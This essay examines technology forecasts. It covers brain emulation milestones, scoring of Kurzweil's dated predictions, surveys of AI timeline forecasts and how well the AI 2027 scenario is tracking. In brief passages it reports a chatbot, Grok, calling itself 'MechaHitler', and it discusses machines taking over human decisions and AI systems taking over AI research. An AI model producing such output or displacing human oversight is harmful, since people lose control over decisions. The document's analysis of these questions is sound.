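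At the current pace of progress, the 2030s look very early for a broad link between brains and machines. Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes, while the human cortex has around 16 billion neurons, more than ten million times as many. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the amount of data researchers can record from brains at once has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. At that rate, a ten-millionfold increase would take about 60 years. This is a crude extrapolation from animal experiments to human implants. A broad link might need only a small fraction of the neurons, but reaching even 1% of them would take over 40 years.

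Medical testing also takes time. Neuralink started in 2016, put its first implant in a person in 2024 and will follow participants in its new trial for two years, so approval is unlikely before the end of 2028. If nanobots also took twelve years or more, a serious engineering project would have to be under way by 2027 for the public to have them by the end of 2039. AI could greatly shorten the design work, but it can't shorten a two-year follow-up.

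### A roadmap that can fail

Whole brain emulation is a more distant goal, yet its supporters have done more to make it testable. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) proposed slicing and scanning a preserved brain, turning the images into a model of its cells and connections, and running the model on a computer. Armstrong and colleagues later praised this plan as one of the few predictions about AI that come close to the scientific method. They also thought it made a convincing case that steady work could reach the goal without a great new insight.

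A simulation has to match the outward behaviour of the original, while an emulation has to produce that behaviour through the same internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it will probably make something up. An emulation would recall the event from a copy of the actual memory, or report having no memory of it. A tester who knows about the event can therefore tell the two apart.

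Sandberg and Bostrom followed the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that designers of an untried technology should list their untested assumptions and the experiments that would check them. Their most important assumption is scale separation, which means that the workings below some level of detail don't matter. Programmers can emulate an old games console without modelling the electrons in its chips, because the games depend only on what happens at the level of bits. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level, which is the kind of advance commitment that Popper asked for.

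Since the makers of a failed emulation can blame missing detail, it matters how many levels they could still try. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven, ending with quantum physics, but their cost estimates limit this escape. They worked out the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough processing power for a human brain, once from the optimistic trend in supercomputers and once from the slower trend in ordinary machines:

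| Level of detail | Calculations per second | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, with their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity in each part of each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| The same with chemical concentrations | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

Most experts at their workshop expected one of the first three levels to be enough. The date of 2019 was too early, because even a thousand of Nvidia's 2025 cards, which cost about a million dollars, perform only roughly 5.6×10¹⁶ ordinary calculations per second, an eighteenth of the requirement. If calculations per dollar keep doubling every two and a half years, a million dollars will buy enough computing power in about 2035, between the two estimates. This tests only the hardware forecast, since a fast enough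 computer is useless without a brain model to run on it.

### Worm, fly and mouse

The roadmap also sets milestones on the way to a human emulation, and most of them lie well ahead:

| Milestone | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A complete inventory of a nervous system, including how each cell behaves | Not reached. Researchers mapped the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, in 1986, but recordings cover only about half of them |
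| An automated process from tissue to working model | Partly reached. AI traces the neurons, but people still have to check the results |
| Emulation of a worm | Not reached. Models reproduce some behaviours |
| Emulation of an insect or snail that can learn | Not reached. Complete wiring maps of fruit flies exist |
| Emulation of a mouse or rat | Not reached. The largest dense map covers about a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain |
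| Emulation of a human | Not reached. The largest map covers less than a millionth of the brain |

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. They gave no deadline, so the lack of an emulated worm eighteen years later doesn't contradict them, but it suggests that the work is harder than they thought. Mapping is no longer the main difficulty. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that new methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, whereas in 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected the checking alone to cost at least $7 billion. The lower estimate works out to about $1.40 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, and at that price a human brain would cost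 roughly $120 billion.

A map shows which neurons connect but gives little information about how strongly or how fast they affect one another. Scientists have to measure these effects in living animals, and nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. For mammals it may never be possible. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to learn the rules that link structure to function in small animals and then apply them to scans of large ones. Researchers don't yet know whether such rules exist and carry over, but they can find out by experiment.

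The difference between a map and an emulation became a public dispute in March 2026, when the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans itself and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the virtual fly works. Virtual sugar or dust activates sensory neurons in a simplified model of the fly's 140,000 brain cells. Every 15 milliseconds, the software reads a few neurons that send commands to the body and passes their commands to separate programs already trained to walk and groom like a fly. Eon's engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and the model mostly lacks learning, hunger and hormones.

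Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a short script could replace the brain model: groom if there's dust, eat if there's sugar, otherwise walk. The video would look much the same. This is a strong objection because the demonstration didn't test whether the behavior depended on the brain model. Eon could answer it in part by scrambling the connections in its model and showing that the simulated fly then behaves wrongly. The 2008 roadmap contains a harder test. Experimenters would train a fly before scanning it, for instance to avoid a smell, and check whether the emulation avoids the smell too. The short script would fail this test because it contains nothing that particular fly had learned.

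Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. Preserving Hope points out that by this standard, earlier models based on fly wiring were also partial uploads. Used this way, "upload" has broadened, as "merge" has, and no longer distinguishes anything. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and measures of success. Eon has at least made a claim that people can check soon. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company intends to emulate a mouse brain within two years, or by about March 2028.

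The maps have improved since then. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) presents one that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gives the map's size as over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Enthusiasts soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examines the code behind several of them and traces most of the skill to extra training. The fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had learned a single song and made little use of what it saw.

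### The same person?

If every milestone is met and a human emulation wakes up, some of the remaining questions can be tested. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a personalised Turing test, in which friends and relatives try to tell the emulation's answers from the original person's. They set aside two further questions, whether the emulation is conscious and whether it is a continuation of the original person. The second matters to anyone who hopes to live forever this way, because the answer determines whether they should look forward to the emulation's future as their own.

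A thought experiment in the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) makes uploading seem safe. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of an awake patient's brain, writes a program that behaves like that layer, and gives the patient a button that switches between the two. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. At the end, the skull is empty and the program does all the thinking. Because no single step seems to kill the patient, the patient seems to survive the whole procedure.

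If pressing the button makes the patient slur words or forget an address, the program is wrong. But if the program sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals the tissue would have sent, the patient will report that everything is fine, even if some experience has disappeared. Searle imagined a patient who slowly goes blind during such an operation while hearing his own voice say that he can see. Chalmers found that hard to believe, because the patient would be thinking clearly yet wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers may be right, but the patient would say the same things on either view.

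The usual objection to uploading is that a copy could exist alongside the original. Suppose the surgeon scans a woman named Anna all at once, removes nothing, and starts the resulting program in a robot. Anna gets up and meets a machine that remembers her childhood and insists it is Anna. They can't both be her, since they are in different places and will lead different lives. She would hardly agree to die just because the robot will carry on. And if the robot isn't Anna while she is alive, it is strange to think that her death would make it her.

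The robot may be running exactly the same program as the machine left in Anna's skull after a gradual operation. Anyone who thinks that Anna survives the gradual operation but that the robot is only a copy must hold that identity depends on history, such as an unbroken chain of small changes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued from similar cases that what matters is whether someone's memories and character continue. He thought they could continue in two people at once, so on his view the question of which one is "really" Anna is less important than it seems. Every measurement of the robot's memories, behaviour and circuits would give the same result whichever view is correct.

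### Moravec's heirs

Even a successful merger might be hard to tell from replacement. If intelligence grows a millionfold because machines supply the extra thinking, the biological brain contributes one part in a million. Comparing the joint system with the machine alone could show what the human adds. In the early 2000s, chess players working with programs could beat programs playing alone, but today's best programs gain little or nothing from human help. If disconnecting the human changed hardly any of the system's decisions, the merger would amount to replacement.

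Moravec expected machines to replace people and was content with that. He called intelligent machines our "mind children" and thought they would inherit the world as children inherit from their parents. His view combines a factual claim, that machines will take over most work and most decisions, with a value claim, that people should welcome them as successors.

The factual claim could turn out to be false, and part of the reasoning behind it has already been tested. In 1988 Moravec put the computing power of a human brain at 10¹³ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2030. A $999 Nvidia graphics card passed that figure in 2018, twelve years early. By 1999 he had raised his estimate to 10¹⁴, according to the list in Sandberg and Bostrom, and a card at the same price in 2025 reached a little over half of that. His hardware forecast was therefore better than Kurzweil's.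 But people still do most paid work, so either matching the brain takes much more computing than he thought or cheap computing isn't enough.

Work and decisions also need separate tests, because machines could take over one without the other. One testable claim about work is that paid hours per adult will fall below a tenth of their 2025 level by 2050 while output keeps growing. Control over decisions is harder to measure, because people may keep the formal right to approve a machine's recommendations long after they have stopped reading them. Researchers could insert deliberately bad recommendations and count how many people catch. A catch rate near zero would mean that the machine was making the decisions, even if people formally approved them.

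The value claim cannot be tested this way. Altman's essay describes nearly the same outcome as Moravec's book, with humans as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Altman thinks this outcome should be avoided. He and Moravec could agree about every observable event up to 2100 and still disagree about whether the outcome was good.

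Facts can still bear on the disagreement. Someone might welcome machine heirs that are conscious and care about what people care about, but not heirs that have no experiences. How the succession happens also matters. Children usually inherit when their parents die of other causes, whereas machines might take over from people who are still alive and object. Moravec most needs to argue for his metaphor's suggestion that the change would be like an ordinary family event.

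Altman prefers a merger because he thinks two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict. This assumes that machines will want to dominate. Hudson noted that the hope of a merger also assumes they will want to bring people with them. A third possibility is that people keep machines as separate tools and stay in charge of them, which Altman now describes as OpenAI's aim. The Nation (2026) quotes his statement of May 2026 that the company wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them", and contrasts it with the 2017 essay.

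## How Kurzweil's dated predictions were scored

Kurzweil's forecasts for nearer dates can be scored because he wrote so many of them down. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and the first two of those years have passed. Volunteers have scored his predictions for both years, and Kurzweil has published his own marks for 2009, which are about twice as high as the volunteers'.

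### Two panels of volunteers

Armstrong and colleagues divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who judged them in random order on a five-point scale from true to false. Since 2009 was obviously a round figure for "ten years from now", a statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and a larger panel. This time 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements, or about 29 for each statement. The news site Slashdot gives the results as percentages:

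| Judgement | 2009 predictions | 2019 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 (27%) | 12% |
| Weakly true | 82 (15%) | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 58 (11%) | 10% |
| Weakly false | 73 (14%) | 15% |
| False | 172 (32%) | 52% |

Of the 531 judgements for 2009, 228 (43%) were favourable and 46% were unfavourable. The paper gives 42% favourable because it adds two rounded figures. One volunteer judged all 172 statements and so made almost a third of the judgements, but averaging by volunteer instead of by judgement changes the results by only about one percentage point. A bigger weakness is that each statement got only three judgements on average.

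A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia judged the predictions more harshly. *Assessing Kurzweil*, the post in which Armstrong first reported the results, gives their ratings as 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong and his co-authors trust this group less because its assessment was neither blinded nor randomised.

Kurzweil did much worse over twenty years than over ten, with only about a quarter of judgements in his favour. The rules explain some of the drop. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* allowed no extra years for predictions to come true and told volunteers to ignore the effects of COVID-19. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, which was false in 2019 and true for a while in 2020. One reader thought he still deserved no credit, because he had described remote teaching as normal rather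 than as an emergency measure.

### What the volunteers agreed on

The volunteers were unanimous about only five of the 2019 statements, all concerning virtual reality, and they judged all five false. Kurzweil expected phone calls to "routinely include" three-dimensional images, people to be unable to tell a projected visitor from a real one, and an artificial sense of touch to be "widely available and fully convincing". He also expected people to use these technologies for medical examinations and sex, and often to prefer them even when their partner was nearby. These statements were easy to judge because they were so far from reality. The five mistakes are related, however, since people won't prefer the technology to the real thing if it isn't convincing.

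The prediction that scored best was that a human underclass would still be an issue. The second best was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases stored almost everything they did. Armstrong thought the privacy prediction was a real achievement for 1999. He also defended the underclass prediction, because many people at the time expected technology to solve such problems.

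Armstrong measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 2 if half the panel says "true" and half says "false". The average was 0.97. The highest was 1.7, for a statement that computation is everywhere, so a student's lack of a computer is "rarely an issue". Volunteers could reasonably call this true or false depending on whether they were thinking of rich countries or the whole world.

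Precise wording didn't always help, because the volunteers also had to agree to apply it strictly. The second-highest figure, 1.6, was for a statement that electronic devices had "fully replaced" spinning disks. Taken literally, this was false, because data centres were still buying hard drives in huge numbers. Volunteers who marked it true or weakly true were probably giving credit for the direction of change.

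"Cannot decide" was most common for Kurzweil's statement that people now fully recognise the brain's many specialised regions, each with its own pattern of connections. Readers objected that anatomists had known most of this long before 1999. The statement looks like a prediction only because he wrote the chapter in the voice of someone living in 2019.

### Kurzweil's own marks

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. He therefore counted 102 of the 108, or 94%, as correct.

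Later that year, Kurzweil reviewed the list again in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) and counted 147 predictions. He marked 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make 127 out of 147, or 86%. In March 2026 the Russian news agency RIA Novosti was still quoting his claim of 86% accuracy. The figure covers only his predictions for 2009, not the much less accurate ones for 2019.

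Predictions that came true late explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's score of 86% and the volunteers' 43%. Without the 12 late predictions, which he rated "essentially correct", Kurzweil's score would still be 78%, and the volunteers had also allowed two extra years. Differences in how the text was divided into predictions may explain more, since Kurzweil counted 108 at first and later 147, while Armstrong counted 172. But most of the gap seems to come from how Kurzweil interpreted his own sentences.

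### Rennie's objections

John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, examined those readings in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, December 2010). His first example was a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that "by 2010 computers will disappear", because they would be small enough to build into clothes and surroundings. This was false if taken literally, but it could be read loosely to mean that phones and other small devices would do much of what computers did. That was already true when Kurzweil spoke, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002. Rennie complained that the predictions had so many loopholes that most were almost impossible to falsify.

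Kurzweil had also predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits, would be in common use by 2009. He marked this correct because makers of image sensors and some other components were using this design. Rennie called such chips a niche product and cited a market survey's forecast that they would have about 25% of the memory market by 2015 and only 6% of the rest. Kurzweil himself quoted a similar forecast in his essay, of 6% for the whole industry by 2015, which is hard to reconcile with the chips being in common use in 2009.

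The third example is more favourable to Kurzweil. He had predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye, and critics marked this false because hardly anybody had one. He answered that he had never said they would be in the majority "or even common", and pointed to products from Microvision and NEC and to a system that US Army units had used for several years. On the wording he quotes, he was right. But a single example is enough to make a prediction that some such display will exist true, so the prediction reveals little about how people would live in 2009.

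Rennie's most serious charge is that Kurzweil insisted on the exact wording of his predictions when it helped him, as with the displays, but accused critics of "myopic interpretations" when it counted against him.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil rightly objected to how one critic selected predictions. The critic listed three accurate predictions and five false ones out of more than a hundred, and nobody can estimate a success rate from examples chosen in that way. The volunteers' assessments are preferable in this respect because they covered the whole list. Kurzweil also had a legitimate complaint about Rennie's article in *IEEE Spectrum*. His objection emphasized the word "foolproof", which the magazine admitted an editor had inserted after Rennie had checked the text.

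He was also right that a verdict can change within months. By his account, nobody could buy a translating telephone in June 2009, but by December translation apps were among the most popular smartphone downloads. Another critic called it "wildly, laughably wrong" to expect a 20-petaflop supercomputer, which performs 20 million billion operations per second, by 2009. IBM was already building one, called Sequoia, and it began running in 2012. Kurzweil could therefore say he was off by three years, while his critic could reply that the fastest computer in 2010 had only about an eighth of Sequoia's speed. When something grows exponentially, a small error in the date corresponds to a large error in the amount, so each side can choose the measure that favors it.

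Kurzweil used the plot of his own film to defend predictions that come true late. In it, a computer fails the Turing test in 2029, so Kapor wins the wager, and then it passes in 2033. Kurzweil accepted that Kapor would have won the money, but asked whose vision of the future would have been correct. He argued that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, not four years.

This is fair as a comparison with those critics, but it isn't a reason to mark a missed date as correct. Judges could instead record the size of the error, which would give Kurzweil credit for near misses while still showing that they were misses. He made the bet in 2002, so a machine that passed in 2033 would have taken 31 years instead of 27, an error of 15%. A prediction from 1999 for 2009 that came true in 2012 took 30% longer than he expected.

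Some of his supporters go further and say that his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. Armstrong turned this into two testable hypotheses. If Kurzweil is always about ten years early, his list for 2019 should look mostly right in 2029, and if he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, it should look mostly right in 2039. One reader gave the first hypothesis a 15% chance and the second 25%. Many of the statements will stay true once they become true, so his score on them should rise as technology advances even if he had no particular skill.

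### One sentence, three scores

The scoring rules can matter more than the facts. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", for example in watches, rings and earrings. He marked the sentence correct. His evidence included shoes with a microprocessor in the sole and health monitors woven into underwear, but also phones in shirt pockets and a line of jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. The scores under two sets of rules might look like this:

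| Part of the prediction | Strict rules | Lenient rules |
|---|---|---|
| Computers come in many sizes and shapes | True | True |
| They are commonly embedded in clothing | False. Few people owned clothes with a computer built in | True. People carried them in their pockets |
| They are commonly embedded in jewellery | False. Such products were rare | True. People wore music players as pins, and shops sold computer watches |
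| Score for the whole sentence | 0 out of 1 | 1 out of 1 |
| Score for the separate parts | 1 out of 3 | 3 out of 3 |

Scorers who agree about what people owned in 2009 can therefore give the same prediction no marks, a third of the marks or full marks. The strict reading is better here because handheld organisers had been on sale since the mid-1990s. If a computer in a pocket counts as "embedded in clothing", the prediction was partly true before Kurzweil published it.

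A reader who reviewed Armstrong's early scoring put Kurzweil's success rate at 10–20%, while Armstrong had put it at about half. The reader thought the results differed mainly because Armstrong accepted a prediction as weakly true if most of it was right, while the reader required every part to be right.

The word "commonly" caused as much trouble as "embedded". One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* calls a thing common if seeing it is unsurprising, and typical if not seeing it would be surprising. Kurzweil seemed to use "typical" for what the commenter calls common, and "common" for anything on sale. He predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and later marked this essentially correct. To get near twelve, he counted the printer and other machines on a person's desk, and noted that some devices contain several processors.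 Stating a number, such as the share of adults who would own a device, would have prevented the argument.

*Predictions Scorecard* shows that a forecaster can settle some scoring questions in advance. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions labelled "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 2049, and he has updated it publicly since. He still scores his own predictions, but he can't decide afterwards that a late arrival was essentially on time.

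### Easy hits and missing rivals

The percentage of correct predictions also depends on how hard the predictions were. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, but wondered why the second had earned a separate point. For the 2019 predictions, volunteers were explicitly instructed to ignore difficulty, so predicting that people will breathe oxygen would count as true. A forecaster could reach 90% under these rules by adding enough safe predictions to the risky ones.

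Rennie raised the same problem about Kurzweil's most celebrated success. In his 1990 book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil predicted portable computers connected to worldwide networks of libraries and information services. The number of people with internet access grew from about 2 million that year to 124 million by 2000. But in 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. The prediction was correct, and useful to anyone who believed it, but other people had already had the idea.

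Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless considered 42% impressive, because many of the statements were quite specific. One was that people would combine the unused capacity of computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers as powerful as a human brain. Their opinion is reasonable, but nobody knows how an ordinary well-informed person would have scored. Random guessing isn't a useful comparison, since almost anyone can do better than a random description of the future. One commenter suggested asking non-experts beforehand which of Kurzweil's predictions they believed. Another recalled doing nearly that in 1999 as a high-school student, marking agreement and disagreement in the margins of the book, and offered to look for the copy.

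The closest comparison to Kurzweil's predictions is a list of 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in a 1967 book, expected by 2000. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, about 45% of them came true, although Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Kurzweil's success rate for 2009 was similar, as was the gap between his confidence and his record. However, Kahn and Wiener were predicting more than 30 years ahead, and their predictions, like Kurzweil's, are vaguely worded and of unknown difficulty.

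The volunteers may also have been biased, because they chose to take part and Armstrong recruited them through a forum whose members follow technology closely. Some readers thought volunteers would know too little about new products and would mark correct predictions as false. Enthusiasts could equally have been too generous. One commenter proposed showing volunteers Kurzweil's arguments and counting how many changed their marks, which would help separate factual errors from disagreements about wording.

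None of the outside assessments comes close to 86%. The New Atlantis, a magazine often critical of futurists, reports that Alex Knapp of *Forbes* also found most of the 2009 predictions wrong. The magazine highlights Kurzweil's claim that computers would have brought continued economic expansion, since 2009 was a year of severe recession.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Kurzweil is only one forecaster. Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, drawn from a set of 257 that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected for the Singularity Institute. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. The predictions clustered around twenty years ahead, but gaps of fifty years between them were common. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

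Armstrong and Sotala's finding that non-experts chose much the same dates as experts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data didn't record who was an expert. The column they had used recorded how each prediction was made, and one possible entry was "expert authority", for a prediction that relied on an expert's judgement without further reasons. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

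Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the type of person who made them:

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although some are very small. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data with 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers in general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. General AI researchers may know more about the subject, or they may have chosen it because they were already optimistic. The data can't separate these explanations. Public statements also tended to give dates about ten years earlier than surveys of similar people, probably because people with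 exciting views are more likely to publish them.

After the correction, predictions still cluster around a wait of twenty years, except among the "others". Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, though the wait should have shrunk over time if forecasters were converging on a real date. AI Impacts warns that most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for a change to show.

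These forecasts were all made by 2012. Most of the forecasters had no working system that resembled what they were predicting, so they got almost no feedback. The median date in the original data was 2030, so at least half of the predictions haven't failed yet. The old cluster is a reason to doubt a forecast that gives no argument for its date, but we can't use it to judge whether a forecaster in 2026 with much better evidence is right.

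### Just in time to be saved

Forecasters' dates may also reflect their hope of living to see the technology. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed in the early 1990s that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds expected the technology to arrive shortly before they would die. In a 1993 talk, she compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn seventy and found that the two matched, but she didn't keep the data.

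Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) proposes a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's own lifetime. Half of the singularity predictions Kelly collected met this condition, assuming the forecasters would live to 100. This is weak support for the law, because under that assumption anyone under 80 who predicts a singularity in twenty years meets the condition, whatever their reason.

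Maes's version is more distinctive because it implies that young forecasters should give later dates than old ones. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 fell within five years of the estimated death date. In the cleaned data, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the expected wait for AI was −0.017, which is practically zero. If everyone had predicted AI for the end of their own life, the correlation would have been strongly negative.

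AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for predictions of human-level AI, but might still hold for predictions of uploading or the singularity. Those would save a person from death more directly, so wishful thinking might affect predictions about them more. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity, and hopes to be alive. He fits the law, but a single case can't show why he chose the date, and he published a calculation for it.

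### From gadgets to a singularity

Kurzweil's record is stronger evidence about some of his claims than others. Suppose that lighter portable computers were 95% likely by 2009 if a singularity is coming, and 90% likely if it isn't. Someone who thought a singularity was 50% likely should raise that only to 51% after seeing them. Twenty such successes would raise it to about 75% if they were independent. But most of them follow from chips getting cheaper and smaller, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

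Successful predictions about phones and laptops support only the modest version of accelerating change. Armstrong and colleagues concluded from the 2009 results that people should trust Kurzweil's model of exponential trends more than his personal judgement, since he seemed to learn so little from his mistakes. Kurzweil wrote that his most important predictions were perhaps those implicit in his graphs, but the graphs projected a faster fall in the price of computing than has since occurred.

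A commenter who looked at both lists thought that Kurzweil had usually expected too much of hardware and biology but had predicted software much better. Chips made of carbon nanotubes were still far off in 2019, but speech recognition, translation apps and the wide use of neural networks had arrived, some only just in time. If this pattern is real, his record supports his forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 more than his forecast of nanobots in the brain in the 2030s.

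The book's predictions for 2029 are the next to come due. Its critics and supporters have three years left to agree on what "common" means and to ask other people how likely they think each prediction is.

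## Recent forecasts with dated milestones

Many of the arguments about Kurzweil's score would not have arisen if he had given numbers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent forecast, gives numbers. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster. Kokotajlo and colleagues found claims about the future often frustratingly vague, so they tried to be concrete, even though this meant describing only one of many possible futures.

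### A chain of four milestones

| Milestone | Definition | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all the mental work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better at AI research than the best human | November 2027 |
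| Artificial superintelligence | Is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

The scenario adds dates to Good's intelligence explosion. The authors use a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up progress on algorithms. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company using AI makes as much of this progress in one week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. The authors assume that better algorithms supply about half of AI progress and extra computing power the rest, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

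A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contained twenty independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them were right would be about 1%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but thinks specific ones are worth making even when each is unlikely.

The authors also considered 2027 the single most likely year, not their median. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, so if 2027 passes without one, the scenario will have failed but his own forecast will not have.

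### How 2025 turned out

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's first year with events:

| Item | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | Best score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual rate of revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June | $500 billion by October |
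| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Already noticeable | Behind schedule, partly because the authors now think it started lower |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on schedule, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| AI assistants for everyday errands | They appear, but few people use them | Correct |
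| Coding agents | They work like employees and take instructions through chat apps such as Slack | Broadly correct, though chat apps mattered less |
| Disturbing behaviour by chatbots | Nothing unprompted as extreme as in 2023–2024 | Doubtful, because the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after partial prompting |

Giving each category equal weight, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the measurable items had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the 15 separate numbers gives 75%, which is more favourable to their forecast. They decided against that method because seven of the 15 numbers concern computing power, which they thought would then count too heavily. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

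The descriptive items were easier. The authors admit that one long passage about how companies train their models was already true at publication. A reader also asked how they could grade a company's lead without naming the company.

Unlike Kurzweil's record, the scenario's has a comparison group, a public survey of forecasts for the same year, which Epoch AI analyses in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the survey's respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, when the actual score was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The scenario's benchmark forecast was also too high, but its revenue forecast was more accurate than the survey's.

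### The entries for late 2026

The scenario predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would make the leading company's work on algorithms 1.9 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of all progress, overall progress would be about 1.45 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. The calculation relies on METR's uncertain guess about AI's share of the acceleration.

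The length of the coding tasks that AI can handle is less clearly on schedule. In a model run that matches the scenario, AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 120 hours, or three working weeks. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports METR's figure of roughly 12 hours in early 2026, for a success rate of only 50%. If that figure doubled every four months, it would take 13 months to reach 120 hours. Growth would have to be faster than that for the scenario to meet its deadline.

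In the scenario, AI also takes some jobs and creates others. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) mentions thousands of job cuts attributed to AI. Marcus's *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* quotes a report that some employers want to hire people back. Both fit the prediction, but it was too vague to be much of a test of the scenario.

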